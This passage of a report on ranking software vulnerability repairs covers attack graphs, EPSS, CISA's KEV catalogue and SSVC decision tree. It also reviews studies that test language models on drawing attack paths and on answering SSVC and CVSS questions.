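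The step probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. Phillips and Swiler suggested getting them from experts' judgments, attack statistics and experiments. A common shortcut is to convert CVSS scores into probabilities, which brings general severity back into a method meant to go beyond it. An organisation can at least test whether its ranking changes under different guesses. In the shop's graph, even if an attacker were certain to gain control of a laptop, the path through the build server would have a probability of only 0.72, below the 0.8 of the direct attack, so the payment server would still come first. But if a filter in front of the payment server cut the direct attack to 0.3, the build server would come first, because the path through it is currently estimated at 0.36. The shop therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how well that filter works, but not a precise estimate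 of how often its employees fall for fraudulent emails.

It could also skip probabilities and look for a set of steps to block, as Sheyner and colleagues did. For the shop, fixing the payment server's flaw and moving the key would block such a set. This gives a list of fixes but not the order in which to make them.

There is also little evidence about how well the graphs predict real intrusions. The tests in the 2005 and 2006 MulVAL papers mostly measure speed and scale. The administrators' decision to repair the image library suggests that they found the output credible, but nobody had used that path to break in. The method is hard to prove wrong, because a path can be worth closing even if no intruder ever takes it, and a successful repair removes the evidence that it was needed. A better test is to compare the graphs with detailed records of actual attacks.

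### Attack graphs drawn by language models

Language models can read reports and technical descriptions that MulVAL can't, so they might save much of the work of collecting facts and writing rules. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on cars. A modern car is a network of small computers, some with wireless connections to the outside and others that control the steering or brakes. As in the shop, an attacker may have to go through an unimportant component to reach an important one.

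The researchers chose four attacks that security specialists had documented, on a Jeep, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan and a BMW. Three experts independently reconstructed each attack as a sequence of steps, then settled their disagreements to establish the ground truth. The AI models received a description of the car's components, outside interfaces and internal connections, along with relevant material from a knowledge base of 12,786 CVEs and 140 documents on security incidents. For each car, the researchers removed the material on that car's attack and hid the make and model. Each AI model made ten attempts at each car, producing 320 graphs in total.

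The main score, out of 100, measures whether the path would work. Once a step fails, all later steps count as failed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 59.0, and the five models with downloadable weights averaged 39.2. Results depended heavily on the car. GPT-5.2 scored 83.9 on the BMW, the highest of any model, but only 40.6 on the Jeep. The experts' description of the BMW attack consisted largely of patterns that also occur in other cars, while the Jeep attack relied on details of that car's systems.

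The models did best at the beginning and end of each attack. They got the way into the car at least partly right in 95% of cases and the final effect on the car in 99%. They did much worse in between, with 15% for the stage where the attacker gets code to run on a component and 33% for communicating with that code afterwards.

Ways in and final effects are similar from car to car, so a model can often get them right from general knowledge, but the steps in between depend on how the particular car works. A similar graph for the shop would start with a fraudulent email and end with stolen card data, but get the build server wrong. It would look convincing to a reader who didn't know the network, and repairs ranked from it could be in the wrong order.

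The Mercedes attack had two routes, like the attack on the shop. GPT-5.2 got the entry step of one route right in all ten attempts, but got a later step of the other route right only once. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got the entry step right nine times and the later step all ten times. A defender who relied on a graph showing only one route might close that route and leave the other open.

At least one invented element, such as a CVE identifier or a network protocol that doesn't exist, appeared in 76.9% of the graphs. The rate ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.2 to 95% for Qwen3-Coder. A made-up CVE identifier is easy to check against the public catalogue, but an invented connection inside a car or a company is harder to catch because the checker needs access to the system or its design documents.

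Pi and colleagues conclude that models can draft threat scenarios at the level of general patterns, but that experts still have to check the implementation details, judge whether an attack is feasible and set priorities. They think this limit holds however capable the model is, because the models weren't given the missing details. The results support this in part. No model ever fully solved the Jeep step that depended on the layout of the car's file system. But ability also mattered on another difficult Jeep step, where Claude and Gemini succeeded in four or five of ten attempts and the other six models never did, although all of them had the same description of the car. The strongest models in the study date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better on steps like that one. They would still need access to the file system, or a description of it, to solve the step that depended on its layout.

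The evidence is weaker for the researchers' claim that the models transferred knowledge from one car to another. The eight models averaged 46.6 with the knowledge base and 47.8 without it, so retrieving similar cases didn't help. The models may have relied on general knowledge from their training, or recognised the cars from their components, since all four attacks were public and well known. Hiding the names makes recognition less likely but doesn't rule it out. One test would be to change a car's layout, for instance by cutting the connection that an attack depends on, and see whether the path disappears from the model's graph. The experiments didn't include such a change.

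Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored every graph, including its own. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash also scored half of them, and the three models largely agreed on which graphs were better, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.84. This agreement makes the comparison between models fairly trustworthy, but it is weaker evidence of whether a score of 59 is good enough for a particular use.

Models do better when the attack has already happened and they only have to describe it. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had five models draw attack graphs from the logs of five security exercises, then compared them with graphs drawn by human experts. The models found 70% to 90% of the experts' key nodes and took less than a minute per graph, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes. The models correctly identified the vulnerability in 24 of 25 cases, and GPT-4o failed to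 do so on one exercise.

Most of the omissions were minor, such as early exploration or the final report, but some errors would matter more for ranking. In one exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 marked four nodes as vulnerable where the expert had marked two, and some of the extra nodes were parts of the report on the exercise. The comparison is small and mostly qualitative, and the researchers' own company makes one of the five models. The task was also much easier than GARAGE's because the logs contained the steps, and a company trying to prevent an intrusion has no such log.

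*CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) uses a language model to turn a CVE description into a formal attack path in which every action has conditions and effects, much like MulVAL's rules. A separate planning program then checks whether the actions can lead from the starting point to the attacker's goal. If they can't, the system sends the error back to the model, which gets up to three more attempts.

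The researchers tested the system on 21 CVEs. GPT-5.5 performed best, with 86.9% of its paths in correct formal language and 78.6% leading to the goal, averaged over versions of the system with and without error messages. Sending error messages back to the model helped more consistently than showing it extra examples, and raised the share of paths that led to the goal by up to 41 percentage points, depending on the model.

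It is harder to tell whether the paths described the right attack. Another language model accepted 93.1% of them, but only 53.8% passed a test of how closely their text matched the expert's. Neither figure is reliable on its own. A correct path can use different words from the expert's, which would lower its similarity score. The language model accepted a larger share of paths than the planner found workable. If the model and the planner checked the same paths, at least 14.5% of those paths were accepted by the model but couldn't reach their goal.

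CVE2AP works from a description of a single flaw and has no information about any company's network, so it would produce the same path for all three of the shop's machines. But the same division of labour could work for a whole network, with a language model collecting facts from documents and configuration files and MulVAL deriving the paths. The derivation would contain no invented steps, but the facts could still be wrong or incomplete. If the model failed to record the deployment key, MulVAL would correctly derive from the remaining facts that an attacker could get no further from the build server, and the shop would leave that server for routine maintenance.

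## How SSVC turns evidence and mission impact into a decision

To rank repairs, an organisation has to estimate how likely attackers are to use each flaw. Many have used the severity score for this, though it is a weak guide to what attackers do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which combines evidence of attacks with the importance of the affected system. SSVC is a decision tree in which an analyst's answers to a few multiple-choice questions lead to an action instead of a score.

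### How well severity predicts exploitation

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, studied the link between high CVSS scores and exploitation. They compared flaws that attackers had exploited (the cases) with other flaws that had similar characteristics (the controls). Medical researchers can use the same method to study the link between smoking and lung cancer, by comparing patients with similar people who don't have the disease.

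The figures appear in an earlier version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013). The National Vulnerability Database then held 49,599 flaws, and the security company Symantec had recorded attacks on 1,277. Of the exploited flaws, 79% had a score of 6 or more, but so did 56% of the others. By these counts, attackers had exploited about 3.6% of the flaws with a score of at least 6 and 1.3% of the rest. The higher-scoring flaws were nearly three times as likely to have been exploited, but if an organisation had fixed every flaw that scored 6 or more, 96% of its repairs would have been to flaws that Symantec had not recorded in an attack.

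In the case-control comparison, patching by CVSS score alone reduced the expected risk by only 3%. Also considering whether attack code existed raised the reduction to as much as 60%, depending on the code's source. Attackers had used 76% of the flaws included in exploit kits, which are packages of attack code sold on the black market, but only 4% of the flaws that had published demonstration code and no kit. Symantec's records leave out attackers who target one company by hand, so these results apply mainly to mass attacks.

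Later data show the same weakness. In the sample studied in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), attackers had exploited 276 of 6,550 flaws, or 4.2%. Fixing every flaw with a severity score of 9 or more would have meant 813 repairs, 69 of them to exploited flaws. This strategy's efficiency (the share of repairs that fix exploited flaws) was 8.5%, and its coverage (the share of exploited flaws that get repaired) was 25%. Lowering the threshold to 8 raised coverage to 49% but doubled the repairs to 1,652. Choosing flaws by severity was about twice as efficient as choosing them at random.

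### Predicting exploitation with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new scores every day, which Empirical Security generates, according to the company's *EPSS Models* documentation. The inputs include the product's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and public attack code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). The developers train a machine-learning model on past attacks to relate these features to exploitation. For version 3, they used 6.4 million recorded exploitation attempts, according to their paper *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023).

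Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* cites evidence of attacks on about 12,000 CVEs every month. This is far more than VulnCheck's 495 for half a year because it includes old flaws that attackers keep trying. In the company's comparison for version 4, fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more covered 74.7% of exploited flaws but meant fixing about half of all CVEs. Fixing every CVE with an EPSS score of at least 5.5% gave the same coverage but meant fixing only 5.9% of CVEs. Efficiency, the share of fixed CVEs that were exploited, rose from 5.9% to 47.3%.

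EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking 1. These are the developer's own measurements, and outsiders can't easily repeat them because, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes, FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model. A member of FIRST's EPSS group also called the process opaque in an older critique on the website of CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre.

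Even a perfect EPSS score would be the same for all three of the online shop's machines. A score of 0.4 means a 40% chance that attackers will use the flaw somewhere in the world within a month, not a 40% chance that they will attack the shop. The shop also can't use 0.4 as a step probability in its attack graph, because each step's probability assumes the attacker is already in a position to try it.

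### KEV and the federal deadlines

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. CISA set it up in 2021 under *BOD 22-01*, a directive that required federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws on the list. According to Automox, a company that sells patching software, agencies had roughly two weeks to fix each KEV entry, and a separate directive gave them 15 days to fix flaws on internet-accessible systems. A new directive replaced both directives in June 2026, according to *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days* (Toulas, 2026).

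Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

- Can untrusted outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the machine?

CVSS scores do not affect the decision. The new deadlines take effect no later than 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive came out. They range from three days to the system's next major upgrade. In the most serious cases, the agency must also check whether someone broke in before the repair.

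The directive doesn't bind the shop, but CISA recommends the approach to other organisations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers. An attacker can automate the attack on the shop's flaw and gain total control. If the flaw isn't in KEV, the shop has three days to repair the payment server and 60 days to repair the build server and the laboratory machine. If CISA adds the flaw to KEV, all three machines need a repair and a check for intruders within three days, including the laboratory machine, which nobody can reach over a network.

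The build server and the laboratory machine get the same deadline whatever the other answers are, because the only question about the machine itself is whether it is publicly exposed, and neither is. The deadlines are maximums, so the shop could still repair the build server sooner, but it would need another reason to. Securin, a security company, gives a similar example with two flaws, one on an exposed web server and one inside a Windows network. Each could wait if an agency considered it alone, but together they would let an attacker on the internet take control of the internal network.

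KEV entries, like EPSS scores, concern attacks anywhere, not attacks on a particular company, and a flaw's absence from KEV is weak evidence that it is safe. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that 23% of the flaws VulnCheck added to its own catalogue in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation dated on or before the day they were published. Neither a catalogue of known attacks nor a score for published CVEs could have given a useful warning in those cases.

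### CISA's decision tree

The federal deadlines leave out how much an organisation depends on a system. CISA (2022) includes this in its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization Guide*, which describes a tree with four decision points:

- **Exploitation** is "none", "public PoC" or "active". A PoC, or proof of concept, is code or a well-known method that demonstrates the attack. "Active" requires credible public reports of real attacks.
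- **Automatable** is "yes" if attackers can reliably automate everything from finding targets to exploiting them.
- **Technical impact** is "total" if the attacker gains full control of the vulnerable software or sees all the information on the system, and otherwise "partial".
- **Mission and well-being** is "low", "medium" or "high". It is high if the organisation's essential work depends directly on the component, or if a compromise could cause irreversible public harm, such as several deaths. It is low if the component matters little to the mission and the possible harm to people is minimal. Everything in between is medium.

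Each of the 36 combinations of answers leads to one of four decisions. "Track" means that the organisation can repair the flaw on its usual schedule. "Track*" means the same schedule, but with closer attention to new information. "Attend" means that supervisors should get involved and the organisation should repair the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means that the organisation's leaders should also get involved and the repair should happen as soon as possible.

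Unlike a CVSS formula, the tree makes it obvious which answer changed the result, so an analyst who disagrees with a decision can trace it back to the disputed answer. But the tree has no "unknown" option. When CISA's analysts don't know an answer, they choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, and the final record doesn't distinguish these assumptions from verified answers. To audit decisions made by a person or an AI agent, an organisation would have to record separately how the person or agent reached each answer.

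### The three machines in the tree

CISA wrote the guide for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, and the guide's mission question covers components that several organisations may use. The shop has to narrow the question to its own business. Selling goods is essential, and the payment server provides that function directly, so the answer for that server is high. The build server supports sales but isn't necessary day to day, so medium is reasonable. The answer for the laboratory machine is low.

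The first three answers are the same for all the machines. Under CISA's guidance, a flaw that lets attackers run code without logging in is probably automatable, and the technical impact here is total. Only the state of exploitation can change over time.

| Machine | Mission and well-being | No known exploitation | Public PoC | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment server | High | Attend | Attend | Act |
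| Build server | Medium | Track | Track* | Act |
| Laboratory machine | Low | Track | Track | Attend |

The payment server has the highest priority until attacks begin, when the build server rises to the same priority. This ranking is better than giving all three machines the same score of 9.8. When attackers are active, the tree also assigns different priorities to the build server and the laboratory machine, which the federal deadlines can't do.

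It does so for the wrong reason, though. The build server gets a medium rating because the programmers need it, not because it holds the deployment key. Moving the key to another machine would sharply reduce the risk, but the build server's answers and decision would stay the same. Another analyst could rate the server low because the shop can manage without it for a day or two. It would then get the same decision as the laboratory machine in every column.

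CISA's definitions exclude the key from all three questions where it might count. For the mission question, a component is essential if its failure may cause the whole mission to fail, but the shop could keep selling if the build server broke down. The danger is what an attacker could do with the server while it is working.

Technical impact covers stolen credentials, but only those that give control of the vulnerable component itself, and the deployment key opens a different machine. The automatable question lets analysts consider chains of vulnerabilities, such as one flaw giving an attacker the access needed to exploit another. But this concerns the steps leading up to exploitation, while the shop's problem is what happens afterwards. An analyst who knew about the key could override the tree and treat the build server as essential, but as with CVSS, someone would have to find the path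 first.

The tree also overrates the risk to the laboratory machine when attackers are active. CISA's definition of automatable accounts for how exposed the vulnerable product usually is, but the tree has no separate question about whether attackers can reach this particular copy. An "Attend" decision would therefore require the shop's supervisors to deal with a machine that only someone in the room can attack.

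### General answers and local ones

Some of the questions have the same answer for everyone who runs the software, and others depend on the organisation.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | In CISA's 2022 tree? | In the 2026 directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have attackers exploited the flaw? | Public evidence | Yes | Yes, through KEV |
| Can they automate the attack? | The flaw and its usual setting | Yes | Yes |
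| How much control do they gain? | The flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders reach this machine? | The organisation | No | Yes |
| How much does the organisation or the public depend on it? | The organisation | Yes | No |
| What can an attacker reach from it? | The organisation | No | No |

In the 2022 tree, the local rating for mission and well-being can change the decision for 11 of the 12 combinations of answers to the three general questions. A component with a low rating never reaches "Act", even when attackers are exploiting the flaw automatically and gaining total control.

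An analyst who answered the general questions correctly and always put "medium" for the last one would still reach the correct decision in 22 of the 36 combinations. This isn't an expected accuracy, because some combinations are more common than others, but it means that correct decisions are weak evidence that anyone considered the organisation. A tester would learn more by checking the mission answers directly.

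CISA publishes answers to the general questions through a programme called Vulnrichment. Each record has fields for exploitation, automatability and technical impact, but none for mission, which CISA can't assess because it doesn't know what each company uses the software for. Minimus, a software company that includes SSVC data in its security advisories, likewise leaves its customers to assess mission and well-being.

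The general answers are incomplete too. According to the 2026 directive, CISA publishes them for every CVE, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found SSVC data for only 45.8% of CVEs in June 2026. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells automatically generated answers and puts its own coverage at 90%, so it benefits from drawing attention to the gap. Automation suits the general questions fairly well because the evidence is public and anyone can check the answers against the flaw's description, but the mission question requires records that only the organisation has.

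The National Vulnerability Database has also cut back. Until April 2026, NIST aimed to "enrich" every CVE by analysing it and adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. That month, NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were still growing. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

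NIST now enriches only CVEs that are in KEV, affect software the federal government uses, or affect critical software. The rest stay in the database with the label "lowest priority". NIST also labelled its backlog from before March 2026 "Not Scheduled", which affected 29,000 CVEs according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE has supplied one. Users can request an analysis by email, and NIST will do it as resources allow.

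The priorities reflect how much damage a flaw could do across many organisations. NIST acknowledges that a flaw outside the priority groups may still have a significant impact on affected systems. If the shop depends on an obscure stock-control program, a flaw in that program could be the shop's most urgent problem and still be labelled "lowest priority".

### Whether EPSS is enough for AI-found flaws

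The surge in AI-found vulnerabilities has made these shortcuts more attractive. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advised companies to fix everything in KEV immediately, then everything above an EPSS threshold they choose. This would reduce thousands of open findings to a manageable list. It is a sensible starting point because EPSS predicts exploitation much better than severity does.

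Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* endorses the advice but objects that it stops too early. EPSS does not account for which software a company runs, which systems attackers can reach, how much those systems matter, or which defences are already in place. Empirical Security argues that security guides often tell readers to "add local context" as if this were easy, although most teams get stuck there. Faster AI repairs would make a poor ranking more harmful, because agents could spend money and break working systems while fixing flaws that posed little danger.

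Empirical Security has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells "local models" that it trains on a customer's assets, controls and repair history. Its post includes no test results for these models. The objection is sound, as the shop's three identical EPSS scores show. However, a local model would also miss the deployment key if the shop's records left it out.

Some security leaders also doubt EPSS's global prediction. According to a daily.dev summary of a CSO Online article, security leaders are divided, and some regard EPSS as obsolete because it relies on lagging data while attackers are getting faster. The concern about speed has some support, since Poireault reports that the median time between a CVE's publication and its entry in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But a median of 80 days still leaves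 time for daily scores to be useful in many cases. Version 5 of EPSS also did better than version 4 on data from May 2026.

Attackers have not so far exploited AI-found flaws unusually often. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, about the same as its overall rate. The more immediate limitation is that EPSS covers only flaws with a CVE identifier. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, but the whole set had only 230 CVE records, so EPSS can't help a company rank the rest.

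Anthropic's guide does contain advice that would protect the shop, in its section on limiting damage after a break-in. It recommends blocking laptops from reaching build systems, blocking build servers from querying production databases, and replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones. The first measure would close the path from an employee's laptop, and the last would make a stolen deployment key less useful. But these measures change the network's design, and the guide's rule for ranking repairs would still give the build server the same priority as the laboratory machine.

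The guide also suggests that a language model could help with the ranking by estimating exposure from information about a company's assets. That estimate alone would not be enough for the shop's build server.

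## Language models answering SSVC questions on 384 vulnerabilities

Analysts have to answer the SSVC questions for every flaw, so a language model that could answer them reliably would save a lot of work. Three of the four answers rest on public evidence, but the fourth, mission and well-being, depends on the organisation. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked language models all four questions, using prompts that specified which of three organisations the model worked for.

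### The set-up

The researchers drew 384 CVEs from the 45,621 then in Vulnrichment, CISA's public collection of SSVC answers. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. For each vulnerability, the models received the public description and any other information in a large open database, such as security advisories.

The prompt also contained one sentence about the model's supposed employer, which was either a country's only electricity provider, a statewide supermarket chain or a small-town leisure centre. The researchers gave these mission ratings of high, medium and low respectively.

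They also compared twelve prompting techniques. Some prompts had no worked examples, and others had one or several, with or without an explanation. Chain-of-thought prompts included examples of step-by-step reasoning. Other techniques told the model to plan first, to criticise and revise its own answer, or to imagine itself in a role or situation. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they ran every combination three times. The total was 165,888 queries (384 vulnerabilities × 4 models × 12 techniques × 3 organisations × 3 trials).

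The models answered the four questions, with "unknown" as an option, and a program ran their answers through CISA's decision tree to get the final decision.

### Scores on each question

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a model labels 40 of the flaws as exploited by attackers, and 16 of those are among the 20 that CISA lists as exploited. Its precision, the share of its labels that were correct, is 16/40 = 0.4. Its recall, the share of exploited flaws it found, is 16/20 = 0.8. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.53. A perfect score is 1.

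The table shows each model's best F1 score on each question across the twelve techniques. Choosing the best score after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well the models perform.

| Question | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Automatable | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
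| Mission and well-being | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Gemini did best on exploitation, where public reports often contain the answer, and worst on mission, where its F1 score of 0.43 was close to random guessing. The three mission ratings were equally common, so if F1 is averaged over them, random guessing would score about 0.33 and always giving the same rating would score 0.17. The other three models did worse than random guessing, perhaps because they kept giving the same rating or answered "unknown".

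Adding chain-of-thought examples to the prompt raised Gemini's score on exploitation from 0.57 to 0.79 but lowered its score on mission from 0.40 to 0.33. The other three techniques with examples showed the same pattern. Mission scores may have fallen because Gemini copied the ratings in the examples, which would have suited the organisation in the example but not necessarily the one in the prompt. A company that tuned its prompts on questions about public facts, where answers are easy to check, could make answers about its own environment worse without noticing.

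### Too many urgent decisions

Gemini's answers led to the correct decision in 54% of queries, GPT-4o mini's in 28%, DeepSeek's in 21% and Claude's in 19%. Wrong decisions were usually too urgent. Claude's decisions were too urgent in 64% of queries and not urgent enough in 2%. Gemini's errors were more balanced, at 19% and 12%. DeepSeek reached no decision in 47% of queries, nearly always because it answered "unknown".

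"Track", the least urgent decision, was correct for 79% of all queries. A program that always printed "Track" would therefore have beaten every model on accuracy, though it would have missed every urgent flaw. This is why the researchers also used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the leisure centre, always answering "Track" would match the answer key on 369 of the 384 flaws, or 96%. But because "Track" is nearly always correct there, chance agreement is also 96%, and kappa is zero.

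For the power company, kappa was between 0.06 and 0.10, which is barely better than chance. Only DeepSeek reached the band the researchers call "fair" on a weighted version of kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, such as "Attend" instead of "Act".

Errors on the public questions explain much of the over-rating. Claude's answers led to "Act" in 62% of queries. CISA's tree reserves "Act" for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so Claude must have reported active exploitation at least that often. Under the answer key, only 16 of the 384 flaws (4%) warranted "Act", even at the power company.

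### The same flaws in three organisations

The breakdown by organisation is more useful for judging whether the models used local information. The 384 flaws and the correct answers to the three public questions were the same for every organisation, and only the sentence about the employer changed. The table shows how often each model's answers led to "Attend" or "Act".

| | Leisure centre | Supermarket chain | Power company |
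|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 3% | 4% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12% | 18% | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25% | 28% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 66% | 66% |

In the answer key, urgent decisions were five times as common at the power company as at the leisure centre. Claude's share of urgent decisions was practically the same across the organisations, and GPT-4o mini's varied by no more than three percentage points. Gemini's and DeepSeek's shares moved in the right direction, but by about half as many percentage points as the key's. Gemini seems to have treated the leisure centre differently from the other two organisations, but those two much alike.

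A low mission rating rules out "Act", so whenever the result for the leisure centre was "Act", the model had rated the mission medium or high. This happened in 62% of Claude's queries about the centre and 42% of GPT-4o mini's.

These results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Three of the models date from 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025, and the researchers left out the stronger models of the time because they cost too much. Current models may well respond properly to a sentence about a leisure centre. The experiment also has a problem that a better model wouldn't solve.

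### How the researchers marked the mission answers

Vulnrichment contains no mission answers, so Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues used the rating they had assigned to each organisation as the correct answer. They explain this in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a follow-up they presented at a workshop in February 2026. The correct answer was "high" for all 384 flaws at the power company and "low" for all of them at the leisure centre.

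CISA's question is about the component, though. A flaw in a photo gallery on the power company's recruitment website should not get the same high rating as a flaw in the software that controls its generators, but a model that made this distinction would lose marks. The leisure centre's booking system might also deserve more than "low", since the centre can hardly operate without it. The prompt left out what the organisation used the software for, so a careful analyst would often have had to answer "unknown", which would also have been marked wrong.

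A model could have earned a perfect mission score by ignoring the flaw and always giving the rating assigned to its employer. If told that it worked for an online shop, such a model would give the payment server, the build server and the laboratory machine the same mission rating. A high mission score therefore would not have shown that a model could judge risk on a particular machine, although the low scores show that the models didn't simply give the employer's rating.

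Al Haddad and colleagues acknowledge that their one-sentence descriptions may have given too little detail. They also listed the possible answers in a fixed order, which can bias language models towards the first or last option. They suggest that future work use detailed profiles of an organisation's risks and randomise the order of the options. Detailed profiles would help only if the answer key also took account of what each component does.

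### Old flaws, new flaws and memorised scores

Models may do well on a test because they saw the answers in training. The follow-up study tested for this by comparing 192 vulnerabilities from before August 2023 with 192 from after 1 November 2023. The earlier vulnerabilities fell within the training period of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the later ones came after it. The study left out DeepSeek but kept the twelve techniques, three organisations and three trials.

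The models did slightly worse on the older flaws, with an average F1 score of 0.39, than on the newer ones, where it was 0.44. If they had relied on memorised answers, they should have done better on the older flaws. The p-value was 0.075, meaning that a gap this large would appear about 7.5% of the time if there were no real difference. That figure is rough because the test treated 144 combinations of model, technique and question as independent, although they share the same three models and the same flaws.

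Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated or conflicting reports in the training data may have caused the models' errors on older flaws. This is possible, but the researchers had no access to the training data, and the older and newer flaws may differ in other ways.

The comparison also can't rule out memorisation in general. CISA opened the Vulnrichment repository in April 2024, after all three models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised its answers for either group. They could have seen CVSS scores and news of attacks for the older flaws, and these would have helped with some questions. But the study provides little evidence about models trained later, which may have seen the Vulnrichment answers.

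Under the researchers' answer key, the correct mission rating did not depend on the flaw, so a model that used only information about the organisation should have scored about the same on older and newer flaws. Gemini scored lower on the newer flaws with all twelve techniques. With its best technique, it scored 0.47 on the older flaws and 0.39 on the newer ones. Something about the flaws must have affected its mission ratings. This may have been the software's purpose, which would be sensible to consider, or the flaws' general severity, which should not have affected an answer about the organisation. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

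The answer key for the public questions contains at least one error. The researchers found that Vulnrichment lists no known exploitation or demonstration code for a 2019 vulnerability, although the public archive Exploit-DB has an entry with code. A model that answered correctly from the archive would be marked wrong.

### Predicting base scores from descriptions

Researchers have tested newer models more often on general severity. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies covered here, asked six models for the eight CVSS version 3.1 base metrics of more than 31,000 CVEs, giving them only each CVE's description. The researchers treated the published metrics as the correct answers.

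GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 79% per metric, compared with 57% for always choosing the most common answer. Its advantage varied widely by metric. It got the damage to integrity right 78% of the time, compared with 37% for the most common answer, but on attack complexity it scored 84.7% against 83.9%. The score for each flaw depends on eight metrics, and if the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. The true share is likely to be higher, because errors probably cluster in the harder cases.

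The models tended to fail on the same entries. According to the paper, all six gave the wrong availability rating for 28.7% of the CVEs. The paper gives a similar figure of 17.9% for attack complexity, but that can't be a share of all CVEs because GPT-5 alone was wrong on only 15.3%, so the overlap figures may be unreliable. Better evidence is that average accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.5% when the researchers trained further programs to predict each metric from all six models' answers. Combining the models should have helped more if they had made different mistakes.

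Jafarikhah and colleagues blame the descriptions, which often omit details such as the privileges an attacker needs. This is plausible, but they have little direct evidence. They asked GPT-4o why it had misclassified some of the CVEs, and a model's account of its own error may be only a reasonable guess. Accuracy was not strongly linked to a description's length, the number of products and organisations it named, or a measure of its information content. Errors in the published scores would also make all six models appear to fail on the same CVEs.

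This study also found much clearer signs of memorisation than the comparison of old and new flaws did. On 1,000 CVEs from 2024, adding the product's name and weakness type made little difference, but adding the CVE identifier produced a large improvement, which the researchers attribute to models recalling the published scores. They therefore removed the identifiers from the main experiment, although a model could still recognise a well-known flaw from its description. An AI agent at a company will normally see the identifier, so it may give a correct base score by looking it up or remembering it, without assessing the flaw.

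### Adding context from the code

If descriptions leave out too much, a model could look for the missing facts in the software itself. *CoSA* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a flaw in an image library to show why this can matter. The faulty function decodes GIF images and, on its own, appears to handle only local files. But another function in the library, which eventually calls it, has an option to skip the security check on a web connection. Images can therefore come from the internet, which fits the published attack vector of "network".

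CoSA first maps which functions in a project call which others, and keeps those close to the flaw. A language model then works outwards from the faulty function, noting relevant facts and choosing where to look next. Functions that lead to the faulty one help show how an attacker could reach the flaw, and functions that the faulty one calls help show what damage could follow. The language model summarises its notes for each metric, and a smaller trained model assigns the ratings.

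This system put 47.2% of flaws in the correct severity category, compared with 41.3% for the best system that saw only the faulty function. GPT-4.1 scored 23.8% when asked directly. The dataset's 6,816 metric ratings cover 852 vulnerabilities, with about a tenth held back for each test, so the gain over the best alternative is about five vulnerabilities per test, although the results are averaged over three such splits. The extra context lowered accuracy on attack vector, the metric in the paper's own example, from 73.4% to 67.9%.

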